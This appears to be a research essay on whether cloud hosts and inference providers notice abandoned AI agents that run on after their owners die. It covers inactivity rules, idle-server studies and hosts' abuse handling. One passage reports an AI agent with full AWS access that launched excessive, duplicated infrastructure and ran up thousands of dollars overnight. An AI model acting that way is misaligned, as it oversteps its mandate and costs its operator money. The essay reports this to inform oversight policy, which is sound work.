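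*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) reports a field experiment with about 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper between May and August 2018. Each reader saw an offer for a two-week or four-week trial, either free or for €0.99. Some trials turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, and others ended automatically. The contracts available after the trial were the same for everyone, and readers could cancel by phone, letter, email or a message through the website.

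Readers who saw the automatically renewing offer were 35% less likely to take out any subscription during the trial period, and 23% less likely to do so at any point during the trial or the next 20 months. Many evidently avoided subscribing because they recognised the risk of automatic renewal.

Miller and colleagues estimate that a subscriber who did accept and later wants to cancel has an 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month. The remaining 15% chance of cancelling is close to the 18% in the American card data, although the method and the product were different. More than half of the readers whose subscriptions renewed automatically did not visit the website in the two weeks after the trial. Miller and colleagues classify about 46% of readers as inert, and estimate that only about 8% of these fail to anticipate their own inertia.

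Automatic renewal brought in more money in the first months after the trial. By month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate still favoured automatic renewal by about 2.5 cents per reader. The newspaper lost subscribers but apparently no revenue. Miller and colleagues suggest that firms offering easy cancellation and timely reminders might earn more, but their revenue figures don't show this.

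*Selling Subscriptions* probably overstates what inertia earns a seller overall. Its figures are still a reasonable guide to what a host would lose if it searched for inactive customers among those it already has and reminded them that they were paying.

Foresight may also protect hosting customers less than it protects newspaper readers. A reader loses little when a trial ends automatically, but a business may lose its website when its server contract does, so even a customer who expects to forget the account may choose automatic renewal. Customers who know they put off cancelling things also may not have planned for their own death.

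### Idle servers in company data centres

Before most companies rented their computing, they had the same problem with machines they owned. Koomey and Taylor (2017), in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, called a server comatose if it showed no network, user, memory or processor activity for six months. Their first study, published in 2015, found that about 30% of roughly 4,000 physical servers at five sites were comatose.

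The follow-up used 2015 data on more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines, according to Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*. About 30% of the virtual machines were comatose, as were about a quarter of the physical servers at companies that had done nothing about the problem.

Four of the original five sites stayed in the study. After their managers saw the first results, the share of comatose physical servers at those sites fell from 34% to 8% in a year. (Koomey's summary also describes this as one enterprise going from 30% to 8%.) The managers could have removed most of these machines earlier, but they had not known how many there were.

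These figures are old, and they come only from sites that used the discovery tools of one company, TSO Logic, so they may not be typical. The published definitions also give the length of the six-month period as 5,760 intervals of 15 minutes, which is only 60 days.

The studies are good evidence of neglect, but they cannot show that a cloud seller has a motive to ignore idle machines. A company that owns an idle server saves money by switching it off, whereas a cloud seller earns income from the idle machines its customers rent. There is therefore no reason to expect a similar fall to 8% among cloud sellers.

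Koomey and Taylor would not have counted a working agent's machine as comatose either. The dead developer's agent wakes every hour, so its machine would show activity in about 25% of the 15-minute intervals, above the 5% at which they counted a machine as active. If an agent woke only once a day, its machine would show activity in about 1% of intervals, and they would have called it idle but not comatose.

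### Idle machines in the cloud

*Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on rented machines. It covers more than a billion virtual machines that nearly 100,000 firms rented from one large cloud provider. The data are from parts of 2017 to 2019 and the year to June 2023, so they don't describe the present. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft, and a cloud company has little to gain from exaggerating how much its customers waste, so the study is more trustworthy on this point than most.

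Brand and colleagues call a machine idle if its processor use stays below 10% for seven days, ignoring the busiest 5% of the time so that a brief spike from a software update doesn't count. They call it overprovisioned if a smaller machine could have done the same job. On average, firms made productive use of only about 60% of the computing they rented. The other 40% includes both kinds of waste, and the owner of an overprovisioned machine may still be watching it closely.

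This measure could also classify a working agent as idle. When an agent uses an inference provider, most of the computing happens on the provider's machines, so the agent's own processor may do little even while the agent writes to hundreds of strangers. Koomey and Taylor would have noticed the network traffic, but Brand and colleagues had only limited network data, which they used to check their main results.

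The more efficient half of firms shut down 37% of idle machines on the day they fell idle, compared with 18% for the less efficient half. The calculation includes only machines that were switched off before the data ended, so the figures describe slow owners and leave out absent owners whose machines were never switched off.

The study also shows how providers profit from the waste. Cloud customers usually pay a fixed rate for every hour they hold a virtual machine, whether or not they use it. So even though billing is metered, an idle machine earns the provider as much as a busy one, and it uses only about half as much electricity as a fully loaded one. The provider typically can't rent the capacity to anyone else while it sits idle, but this matters mainly when capacity is scarce.

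Cloud platforms give customers tools that show their usage and often suggest removing underused machines, which is some evidence against the view that providers are happy to let customers waste money. Brand and colleagues found that firms with below-median efficiency were 60% more likely to leave the cloud, so a provider may keep a wasteful customer for longer by helping it save money. This commercial incentive doesn't apply to absent operators, who weren't going to leave anyway.

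Companies that sell cost-cutting tools also publish estimates of waste. Lucidity's *Azure Cloud Waste Audit Reveal and Savings Strategies* puts it at about 29% of spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and takes the figure from Flexera, another vendor. Both companies benefit if customers believe waste is high. The figure also includes oversized storage and unused discounts, so even if it were exact, it would be of little use for estimating abandonment.

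Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* describes how the company's IT department used to find unused machines with a "scream test", switching a machine off and waiting to see who complained. The department now has 98% of its IT resources in Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, and can automate much of the search. It is therefore technically feasible for a cloud company to find unused machines, at least when it pays for the waste itself. Microsoft can also search its own machines much more easily than its customers', because it can ask its staff what a machine is for and won't lose a customer if it switches off the wrong one.

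## Where providers' own rules look for inactivity and where they do not

Microsoft looked for idle machines that it was itself paying for. A provider that acts only for profit can likewise be expected to look for inactive free accounts and leave inactive paid ones alone. Comparing free and paid accounts at the same company tests this fairly cleanly, since the company has the same staff and similar usage records for both.

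### Free and paid accounts at the same company

Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, also hosts small applications called Spaces. According to Hugging Face's *Using GPU Spaces*, a Space on free hardware goes to sleep after 48 hours without use, and the next visitor wakes it. A Space on paid hardware runs indefinitely by default, "even if there is no usage", and its owner pays for every minute. The cheapest graphics processor costs $0.40 an hour, so a forgotten Space on one would cost about $290 a month. Owners can set a sleep time and pay nothing while the Space sleeps, and Hugging Face stops charging if the software starts to fail.

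Supabase, which hosts databases, pauses free projects that receive too few database requests over seven days. Supabase's *Project Pausing* says that the company never does this to paid projects, and that a customer who wants to pause one must first move it to the free plan. The exemption dates back to at least 2024, when it appeared in Supabase's *Paused Free Plan projects are restorable for 90 days*.

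Appwrite sells similar ready-made services to app developers. In February 2026 it began pausing free projects after seven days without development activity, citing the cost of idle infrastructure (Appwrite, *Free plan update*, 2026). Four months later it announced that it would also delete paused free projects after 90 days (Appwrite, *Paused free projects are deleted after 90 days*, 2026). It promises never to pause or delete a paid project for inactivity.

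Oracle offers small virtual machines for free and may take back idle ones. Oracle's *Always Free Resources* defines idle as a week in which processor use stays below 20% for 95% of the time and network use is also below 20%. A similar test for memory applies to some machines. Oracle's *OCI Cloud Free Tier FAQ* states that free accounts left idle for 30 days "may be deemed abandoned" and closed.

Providers wait much longer before deleting a whole account. *Account Inactivity*, from the online programming service Replit, sets the period at one year without a login for free accounts. Google may delete a personal account after two years without use, though it excludes accounts set up through an employer or school.

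| Provider | Trigger for free accounts | Waiting period | Warning | Effect | Paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No use of the Space | 48 hours | None stated | Space sleeps until the next visit | Space runs indefinitely by default |
| Supabase | Few database requests | 7 days | Email about a week before | Project pauses, and the owner has a year to restore it | Exempt |
| Appwrite | No development activity | 7 days, then 90 days paused | Email before deletion | Project pauses, then Appwrite deletes it | Exempt |
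| Oracle | Low use of the machine | 7 days | Email, according to customers | Oracle may reclaim the machine | Exempt, according to a customer's copy of Oracle's email |
| Replit | No login | 1 year | None stated | Replit may close the account and delete its data | Exempt |
| Google | No signed-in use | 2 years | Emails to the account and any recovery address | Google may delete the account and its data | A current subscription counts as activity |

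All six companies treat paying customers as the theory predicts. However, they are not a random sample, and a company without a free plan offers no comparison between free and paying customers. Google counts a running subscription as proof that an account is active, so someone who died two years ago can count as active if their card still works.

### What counts as activity

Even on free accounts, most of these rules would do a poor job of finding an abandoned agent. Supabase counts requests from software as activity and suggests that owners send some to avoid a pause, saying that a few a day are typically enough. An agent that used its database every hour would therefore keep its project from being paused.

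Oracle measures how heavily a machine is used, which has little to do with whether anyone is monitoring it. It might stop a useful agent that does most of its computing on an inference provider's machines, but leave an abandoned agent running if it is stuck in a demanding loop. Google counts sending an email while signed in as activity, so an agent that answered messages from its dead owner's account might keep that account open.

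Replit and Appwrite come closer because they check for human activity. Replit looks for logins, while Appwrite looks for development work in its Console, the website where customers manage their projects. On Appwrite's free plan, an agent could answer strangers all week and still lose its server when Appwrite pauses the project. The pause also stops scheduled jobs that might otherwise restart it. It is therefore practical for a hosting provider to test for human activity, and these two companies already do so for customers who don't pay.

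### Why paying customers are exempt

Providers may exempt paying customers from inactivity rules to avoid losing revenue, or for fear of shutting down a customer who is still using the service. Appwrite gives the second reason, telling paying customers that its rule will not affect their "production workloads".

The fear is reasonable. In *OCI wants to reclaim my idle Always Free instances*, a post on Oracle's customer forum, a user complained that Oracle had flagged two machines that ran 24 hours a day. Oracle had sent a similar warning about three months earlier and then stopped them. Another user, in *Trying to upgrade to Pay As You Go from free tier*, could not understand why Oracle called a machine idle when its services were in daily use. Two complaints are too few to show how often this happens, and all three machines may well have met Oracle's definition of idle. But wrongly flagging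 a paying customer's machine could lose Oracle a contract, while the same mistake does it little harm when the customer pays nothing.

Some details of the rules don't fit a simple revenue motive. Oracle's email to the second customer said that upgrading to a pay-as-you-go account would protect the machine. But Oracle says pay-as-you-go customers pay only for what they use beyond the free allowance, so a customer could upgrade, stay within the allowance and keep an idle machine for nothing. Perhaps Oracle values the chance of a later sale. Google also spares any account that has ever been used to buy a digital book or film, though an old purchase brings in no further income. It presumably doesn't want to delete things people have paid for.

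Hugging Face's rules fit the revenue explanation better. *Spaces Overview* says that most applications that need computing now require a paid plan, even on the free hardware, and that a Space on that hardware still goes to sleep. A customer on a paid plan therefore also has to pay for the hardware to keep the Space awake.

A mistake would also do little harm at Hugging Face, because a visitor can wake a sleeping Space. If such mistakes were the only concern, the company could put unused paid Spaces to sleep after, say, a year, and the worst result for most owners would be one slow visit. But owners of paid hardware are partly paying for constant availability.

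Providers may also search paying accounts for inactivity without announcing it. A fraud team could review customers who have been silent for years, and it would have good reason not to publish its thresholds. A sales team could telephone them. Neither practice would necessarily appear in published rules. However, Appwrite, Supabase and Replit have promised not to pause or close paying customers' projects or accounts for inactivity, so they could write to the customers they found but not shut them down for inactivity alone. Oracle, Google and Replit have rules that let them close free accounts, but those rules don't show how often they do it.

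### A detector that reports to the customer

Google Cloud, Google's computing rental business, has a tool that looks for absent owners on paying accounts. It started as a clean-up of Google's own projects. (A project holds a customer's machines, data and permissions.) Melnyk and Inamov (2021) write in *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender* that Google's security team had been worried about forgotten projects, which tend to miss security updates and may hold powerful access keys.

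Google quickly found projects that might be abandoned, but deciding what to do with them was harder. It had to tell abandoned projects from those that were quiet by design, such as a project that exists only to hold a login token, and avoid deleting anything a live service needed. After using a prototype to clean up many of its own projects, Google tested the tool with customers and often found organisations with thousands of unattended projects.

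The tool reads several kinds of record:

- calls to Google's programming interfaces, and logins by software accounts
- network traffic in and out
- which services are running up charges
- the number of active machines, database jobs and storage requests
- whether the project's human owners have done anything in it

Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* currently looks at 30 days of use by default, and an organisation can extend this to a year. It recommends deleting a project if use is low and no login token has been active for 180 days. In an organisation with more than 50 projects, low use means roughly the least-used tenth, so an organisation with 1,000 projects will have about 100 that count as low-use even if somebody looks after all of them. The token test will remove some of these, but the number of recommendations is still a poor estimate of how many projects people have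 abandoned.

Google also suggests assigning a new owner when a project is busy but all its owners have been inactive on it for 90 days or have left the company. This recommendation is much closer to what a search for abandoned agents would need, because it can identify a busy machine with no active owner, which Hugging Face's and Oracle's idleness tests would miss. It also aims to replace the missing owner, whereas the usual response to inactivity is to switch something off.

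The results go to the customer's own project owners, administrators and billing staff, who have to enable the tool before they can see them. If the dead developer had rented her machine from Google Cloud, her project would probably count as busy, because her agent wakes every hour. After 90 days the tool might well recommend giving the project a new owner, but as its only owner, she would be the only person who could read the recommendation.

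Google's tool works far better for a company that has forgotten one project among many. Decathlon, a French sports retailer, deleted 775 projects after testing it, and its cloud security officer reported that nobody complained. Google chose this story for its launch announcement, so it may not be typical. A customer that deletes a useful project has 30 days to restore it, although Melnyk and Inamov warn that some data may be lost.

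Giving customers the findings also spares Google the cost of wrongful suspensions, which is the largest cost in the worked example. The customer decides what to delete and bears the consequences of a wrong choice, while Google keeps a customer who is grateful for the savings. When no customer is left, Google would have to act on the findings itself and bear the cost of any mistakes.

Google's tool weakens any claim that providers cannot detect absent owners, because Google already runs the measurements across large organisations. It would still need a way to check whether an individual customer it suspects is really absent, and the quiet project with a login token shows why that is difficult.

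### What inference providers watch for

Inference providers publish rules about misuse, payment and how quickly customers may send requests. None appears to have published a rule requiring paying customers to confirm that someone is still in charge of an account. A provider may block an agent that sends spam or whose card fails, but apparently doesn't ask for this confirmation if the agent follows the rules and its card is valid.

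Flat-rate subscriptions show most clearly what gets a provider's attention, because a customer who uses the service constantly can cost the provider more than the fee. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in July 2025, it said that some people were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model time on a $200 plan. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

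Anthropic also told subscribers that constant background use was straining capacity for everyone, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*. Some customers were breaking its rules by sharing accounts or reselling access. So Anthropic could recognise round-the-clock use and was willing to act on it.

But the limits capped usage whether or not anyone was watching. Anthropic told most customers on its 20x plan to expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, then its mid-sized model. A week has only 168 hours, so on those figures a single agent could run all week without reaching the limit. With the larger Opus 4, whose allowance was 24 to 40 hours, the same agent would stop within two days and start again when the next week's allowance arrived, without anyone needing to check on it.

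In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. To keep using these tools, subscribers had to buy extra usage or switch to an API key, which is billed by use. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed limited capacity and said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of these tools. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying his software's popular features and then shutting out the competition.

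The possible losses were large. The Next Web (2026) estimated that a day of autonomous OpenClaw use would cost $1,000 to $5,000 at metered rates, while a subscription cost $200 a month. Another model maker has claimed a far lower figure, a dollar an hour, for a continuously running agent, so costs evidently depend heavily on the model and the task. The Next Web's estimate also uses Anthropic's prices, which are presumably higher than its costs. Even so, a subscriber who used $100 of access a day, a tenth of the low estimate, would use $3,000 worth a month.

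The April change may have stopped some abandoned agents by accident, without Anthropic needing to know which operators were absent. Subscribers had to do something to keep an OpenClaw agent running. If the operator was dead or had lost interest, the agent would presumably have stopped making model calls once Anthropic enforced the change.

The change didn't last in that form. In May Anthropic announced that it would bill outside use of its agent-building toolkit at metered rates. It withdrew that plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start, as *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* reports. On that date, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* said that third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. An update of 7 October 2026 gave some plans monthly credits for metered access but left this arrangement in place.

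Anthropic responded to heavy use mostly by capping it or moving it to metered billing, where the customer pays for every request. Once an abandoned agent is on a metered plan, the provider no longer loses money by serving it. An agent that wakes once an hour to answer a few emails would hardly come near a weekly limit, and a $200 plan used this way would be one of the more profitable subscriptions.

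### Bills that arrive too late

Cloud companies offer metered customers warnings about unusual spending, but these can be slow even when the customer is alive and wants them. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an example from May 2026, based on an account by Lan Tian, a network engineer.

Someone gave an AI agent full access to an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and told it to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists, by sending a message to each address to see what answers. The agent decided it needed five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus other equipment to share the load. It then ran its set-up instructions repeatedly, creating duplicates of the whole system. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

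The operator found out about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS's budget alerts use billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, so they can arrive after the money is spent. AWS records the launch of a new machine within minutes, and an alert on launches would give a faster warning, but the customer has to set it up beforehand.

In another case in the same article, thieves stole access keys from a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. They used the keys to buy Claude model calls through Bedrock, Amazon's inference service, and ran up $14,000 in a day. That was roughly a thousand times a normal month's bill, and the agency still learned of it from its credit card. A rise of this size is presumably easy to detect, but stopping the service automatically is riskier, because a company whose new product has suddenly become popular may show a similar rise.

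AWS later reduced the DN42 bill from $6,531.30 to $1,894. Providers therefore don't always keep the income from a runaway agent, which gives them some reason to catch one early. But they make such refunds to customers who complain. If the operator had died, AWS would probably have kept the full amount, provided the card had enough credit. The agent would have carried on until it finished the job, the card failed or someone else intervened.

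### Netflix's inactive members

At least one large company has chosen to cancel the subscriptions of paying customers who had stopped using its service. In May 2020 Netflix announced that it would write to members who had watched nothing in the year after they joined, or nothing for more than two years. It would cancel their subscriptions unless they confirmed that they wanted to keep them. Netflix said this affected a few hundred thousand people, less than half of one percent of its members.

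Netflix did not publish the cost, but said its financial forecasts already allowed for it. If 300,000 members were each paying $10 a month, the company gave up about $36 million a year, or roughly 0.14% of its 2020 revenue of about $25 billion. The loss would have been smaller than that, since some of those members would have cancelled anyway or had a card expire. Netflix got favourable publicity in return. It acted without an order from a regulator, unlike some companies that have made similar cancellations.

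This is an exception to the idea that companies always hold on to such income, but Netflix faced an easier decision than a host would. People subscribe to Netflix to watch it, so two years without viewing is strong evidence that they have no use for it. A hosting customer may go two years without logging in because the server works well. If Netflix cancelled a membership by mistake, the member had missed nothing and could sign up again in minutes. A host could easily send a similar letter, but if it also cancelled accounts automatically, a customer who overlooked the letter could lose a working business website.

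## Experiments and interviews on what makes a hosting provider act

Published rules show what a hosting provider says it will do about inactive accounts, but little about what its staff notice from day to day or how they respond to complaints. Researchers have tested both with hacked websites, whose owners may also be unaware of what is happening on their accounts. Hacked sites should be easier to find than abandoned ones, because security software can detect many known attacks but can't determine from a site's files whether its owner is still around.

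### Hacked websites at 22 hosts

Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon (2013) ran the closest controlled test, reported in *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites*. They rented shared hosting, a cheap service in which many websites run on one server, from 22 companies. Twelve were popular global hosts, and ten were regional hosts in countries such as India, Algeria and Indonesia.

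They paid for five accounts at each host and simulated a different compromise on each:

- theft of card numbers from an online shop
- malicious code planted on a home page
- a fake bank page that collected personal details
- a program that tried to contact a remote controller
- storage of two well-known malicious files

The attacks were harmless, and scripts repeated them several times a day for 25 days from addresses in several countries. Simulated victims also typed invented details into the fake bank page four times an hour. When Canali and colleagues tried the five attacks on their own server, free security tools caught or blocked four of them. A simple firewall rule would have stopped the other, the program that contacted a controller.

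Only one of the 22 hosts warned its customer about any of the attacks, and it took 17 days. It had found one of the two malicious files but missed the other in the same folder, which suggests an automatic scan that no employee checked. It threatened to suspend the account unless the customer replied within 24 hours.

Eighteen of the hosts had settings that limited what websites could run or connect to, which stopped the program from reaching its controller. But none told the customer that something on the site had been trying to connect every hour for weeks. A general block takes little work because the host doesn't have to investigate any particular account, but it would not stop an abandoned agent that does only what the host allows.

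Lost revenue is unlikely to explain why hosts don't warn hacked customers, because a host that does will usually keep the customer. The cost of looking for hacked customers and the small share of the harm that hosts bear seem to be enough to deter them. Canali and colleagues also point out that customers often aren't paying for monitoring.

Customers who paid for monitoring did little better. Canali and colleagues tested six add-on security services costing up to $30 a month. One service listed a malicious file as suspicious on its website but sent no alert. It later detected a page with planted code, a day after the researchers reported the page to public blacklists. The paper also cites a survey of 600 owners of hacked websites, in which 49% had learned of the problem from a browser warning and only 7% from their host. The owners volunteered, so they may not be typical.

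### More checks at sign-up than afterwards

The same hosts could be strict before they accepted a customer. Seven of the twelve global hosts asked for identity documents for at least one account, usually a passport or driving licence and a copy of the payment card. Only one checked every account. Two sent some of their requests after the website was running and took it offline for several hours.

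The experiment itself may have prompted some of these checks, since several registrations with the same billing details look suspicious. The regional hosts asked for much less, and three of them let customers register on a single page. Canali and colleagues suggest that regional hosts were more afraid of losing customers.

Fraud at sign-up costs a host money directly, because the owner of a stolen card can have the payment reversed. To prevent this, global hosts were willing to annoy honest customers and interrupt a live website. They put far less effort into watching accounts after the payment went through. An identity check doesn't show whether the customer will still be around three years later, although the name and phone number could help a host look for the customer or an heir.

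### How hosts handled complaints

From the 25th day, Canali and colleagues posed as ordinary internet users and complained about the fake bank page and the stored malware, once a day for up to five days. Half of the hosts never replied. Of the eleven that did, seven replied by the next day, while one took 16 days on average. (The paper's conclusion says that only 36% of hosts reacted, which would be eight of the 22. It doesn't explain the difference, but some hosts may have replied without doing anything useful.)

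Five hosts suspended at least one account, and four removed files. One host deleted everything on the site, including the harmless pages, without telling the customer. Another found one malicious file and asked the person who had complained whether he wanted it removed.

Three global hosts closed all of the researchers' accounts after complaints about accounts at two of them. The hosts seem to have shared support staff, who noticed that the accounts belonged to the same group and treated them as fraud. Some hosts can therefore investigate customers quite thoroughly once they have a reason to.

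Canali and colleagues also sent false complaints about clean websites to the other 19 hosts. One complaint said a page of news headlines offended the writer's religion, and another said it looked like a phishing page, a fake that tricks people into giving away passwords or card details. Five hosts believed at least one of these complaints. One suspended the account, one deleted every page, and one reset the password and disabled the home page. The other two threatened to suspend the account. Only four hosts checked the site and replied that it was clean.

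These reactions are hard to reconcile with the idea that hosts mainly fear shutting down live customers. At least three hosts disrupted a clean website because a stranger had complained. The accounts may have cost only a few dollars a month, leaving the hosts little to lose. The worked example's $2,000 cost for a wrongful suspension is probably too high for such customers, and lost revenue would matter relatively more if the true figure were lower.

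The effect of a complaint on an abandoned agent depends on the host's response. Three hosts sent the customer an ultimatum after a complaint, but none carried it out when the deadline passed, so their threats would have had no effect on an agent whose owner was dead. A suspension would stop the agent, probably for good, because the customer usually had to reply or send a signed statement to get the account back. The host could end the problem this way without learning that the owner was gone.

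### What hosts say they do

*Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) draws on more recent interviews about how companies handle reports of security flaws. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the researchers spoke to 24 people in 11 countries, each from a different company. Twelve of the companies mainly sold shared hosting, eight sold virtual machines and four were web agencies, which build and manage sites for clients.

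Most hosts said they were responsible for the servers and that customers were responsible for the software they installed. If someone reported a weakness in a customer's website, the host would typically forward the report and leave any fix to the customer. Almost all said they removed phishing pages, malware and illegal content when they had evidence of it. Some would also take the whole site offline.

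Contacting a customer takes staff time that is expensive relative to what the customer pays for hosting. Hosts complained that many customers didn't understand security warnings, needed long explanations and refused to pay for a clean-up. One interviewee worked in a unit of about 50 people with hundreds of thousands of clients. Several hosts wrote detailed help pages so that fewer customers would contact them.

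The worked example may therefore be too optimistic in assuming that contacting a customer costs $5. If support requests prompted by the messages raised the average to $20, the cost per abandoned account found would rise from $1,553 to about $1,734, and wrongful suspensions would still be the largest part of it.

Some hosts also acted against hacked websites without waiting for the customer, often because customers were slow to respond. They gave several reasons, and most of them apply less to an abandoned agent:

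| Reason for acting | Would it apply to a quiet abandoned agent? |
|---|---|
| The site threatens the servers or uses more than its fair share | Rarely, since the agent uses little computing |
| Fixing the problem early avoids a support call | No, since an absent owner won't call |
| Extra help keeps the customer loyal | No, since there is no one to please |
| The host feels responsible for harm to the rest of the internet | Yes, if the host knows about the harm |

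Most hosts monitored their systems to keep them running well, and only two said they actively assessed the security of customers' sites. A hacked website often went unnoticed if it didn't disrupt the service or use too many resources. One host said, "our infrastructure does not care about phishing". Hosts that served large businesses or public bodies paid more attention to security, so the findings apply mainly to cheap, standard hosting.

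### Comparing the claims with the tests

The interviews and the 2013 experiment largely agree that hosts don't watch individual customers closely. The hosts' admission of this is fairly convincing because it doesn't flatter them. It is also some evidence that the experiment's main result still holds, although a few hosts now scan customers' files for malware.

The two studies differ more on complaints. Half of the hosts in the experiment ignored genuine reports of phishing and malware, whereas almost all of those interviewed twelve years later said they acted on such reports. Hosts may have improved, but those that agree to an interview are probably more conscientious than average, and they have a reputation to protect. Stivala and colleagues did not test the hosts' claims. Repeating the 2013 experiment at the same companies would show whether they have become more responsive.

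The DNS Research Federation (DNSRF) measured how often companies that manage domain names, the addresses people type to reach a website, dealt with abuse reports within 24 hours. The share rose from 11% in September 2024 to 21% in March 2025. These companies are not hosts, but the low figures are a reason to be cautious about claims of prompt action.

With internal records, researchers don't have to rely on a company's word. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) examined records that Dutch investigators seized from a hosting company in 2020. The company had a reputation for tolerating abuse, so it probably did less about abuse than most hosts. It received about 1.3 million abuse reports over nine years, and the researchers could link only 2.6% of them to a message from the company to the customer responsible. Excluding copyright reports, which made up the majority,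 the figure was 9.7%.

The company responded to very different shares of reports depending on the type of abuse:

| Type of report | Share linked to a message to the customer |
|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material and other harmful content | 45.6% |
| Spam | 19.0% |
| Control of hacked computers, or attacks that flood a site with traffic | 11.1% |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 8.6% |
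| Scanning other computers for openings, or posting spam comments | 3.9% |
| Copyright and trademarks | 0.4% |

This company reacted more often to spam than to malware or phishing, although industry guidelines rank spam below both. A likely reason is that other networks block email from hosts that send a lot of spam, which hurts the host's other customers. Bijmans and colleagues found that threats to the business, such as blocklists, police inquiries and the loss of network connections, influenced the company more than complaints from individuals did. This fits the idea that a host acts when it would bear some of the harm.

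### How much a host's own effort matters

Hosts with many hacked websites often say that they simply have many customers. Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017), in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, tested this with phishing reports from 2015 for 45,358 hosts. They modelled the expected number of phishing sites at host *i*, written $\lambda_i$, as

$$\ln(\lambda_i) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \beta_j x_{ij}$$

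Each $x_{ij}$ is one of four characteristics of the host, and each $\beta_j$ measures how strongly that characteristic is related to phishing. Three describe size: how many internet addresses the host has, how many it uses for websites, and how many website names it hosts. The fourth is the share of those names on shared servers, which reflects the host's business model. Together, the four explained 84% of the variation in phishing between hosts. According to the model, a host ten times as large on all three measures of size would have about 7.7 times as many phishing sites.

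Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues added price in a second step, in which they compared 105 pairs of similar hosts. Price was therefore not part of that 84%, although some of the same researchers say it was in a later paper. Hosts with a more expensive basic plan had less phishing, while those with more popular websites, or more sites using common publishing software such as WordPress, had more. These and other factors explained 77% of the remaining variation.

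The 23% and the remaining 16% come from different samples, so they can't be multiplied to conclude that less than 4% is left for the host's own effort. The model also didn't measure effort directly, so what it leaves unexplained includes attackers' choices and errors in the data as well as the host's effort.

Effort can matter a great deal even if it explains little of the difference between hosts. If no host scanned its customers' files, scanning would explain none of that difference, even if it could prevent most of the harm. The 2013 experiment suggests that the situation may have been similar, since 21 of the 22 hosts detected nothing.

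*Herding Vulnerable Cats* (Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues, 2017) measured hosts' effort indirectly, by examining security on 442,684 websites at 1,259 shared hosts. After accounting for host size, signs of effort such as up-to-date software explained 19% of the remaining variation in phishing and 10% in malware. The model predicted that the tenth of hosts with the most secure website software and control panels would have about a quarter as much phishing as the tenth with the least secure. This is a correlation, and careful customers may choose careful hosts, but it suggests that a host can make a real difference to the amount of abuse.

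Much of that difference comes from prevention. A host can update software for all its customers without knowing which of them have abandoned their accounts, and the updates should make those accounts harder to hijack too. But updates don't stop an abandoned agent that is working as its owner intended.

In *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers*, Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) look for fair ways to rank hosts and propose also measuring how long abuse lasts. Some abuse is inevitable at a large host, but how quickly it ends is a better indication of the host's attitude. Similarly, a large host will have more abandoned agents simply because it has more customers, so it would be fairer to measure how long those agents keep running after their owners have gone.

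### Why a quiet agent draws no complaint

Noroozian and colleagues note that hosts typically learn of abuse only when someone reports it. For a host to act on an abandoned agent, a stranger has to notice a problem, trace it to the right company and persuade that company to act. The agent may never bother anyone enough to make them do this.

For example, the developer's agent might send a wrong answer to one of her clients. The client would probably reply to her address, and the agent might answer again. He might decide that she had become careless, without suspecting that she was dead. Even if he suspected her death, he might not know which company hosted the agent. It would be harder still to identify the inference provider, because an email doesn't normally show which company's model wrote it. Inference providers can therefore expect even fewer complaints than hosts.

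A complaint can also go to the wrong company. Some of the hosts that Stivala and colleagues interviewed rented their machines from a larger provider, and one received abuse reports only through that provider. Each company in the chain has to pass the report on until it reaches the one that knows the customer.

When a host relies on complaints, its chance of stopping an agent depends heavily on how much visible harm the agent does. In an invented example, the agent annoys 200 strangers a year, one in 500 of them complains to the host, and the host stops the agent after half of such complaints. The host then has about an 18% chance of stopping the agent in a given year. The chance falls to about 1% if the agent annoys only ten people a year, and to zero if it annoys nobody.

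Relying on complaints is partly a strength. An agent that harms no one can be left alone with little loss to anyone except the person or estate still paying for it, and the host avoids bothering thousands of live customers. The system works badly when the harm is hidden or comes later. An abandoned agent might slowly leak private data, or do nothing wrong for two years until an intruder takes it over. A complaint would come only after the damage was done, if at all.

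Complaints also tend to describe what an account has done rather than whether its owner is still around. A host may remove one harmful file, consider the matter closed, and leave the agent running.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

No one appears to have published an experiment on abandonment itself. Such an experiment could follow the design of the 2013 study. Volunteers would open accounts at 30 randomly chosen hosts that offer both free and paid plans, each using their own name and card so a host couldn't link the accounts and close them all as fraud. Every account would run the same harmless agent, which would write only to mailboxes the researchers controlled.

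The researchers would randomly assign the accounts at each host to five groups:

| Account | What the volunteer does | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, attended | Logs in every month and answers messages | How the host treats a normal customer |
| Paid, unattended on purpose | Never logs in but answers messages | Whether the host mistakes a live customer for an absent one |
| Paid, abandoned | Never logs in or answers | Whether the host looks for absent customers |
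| Free, abandoned | Never logs in or answers | Whether payment protects an inactive account |
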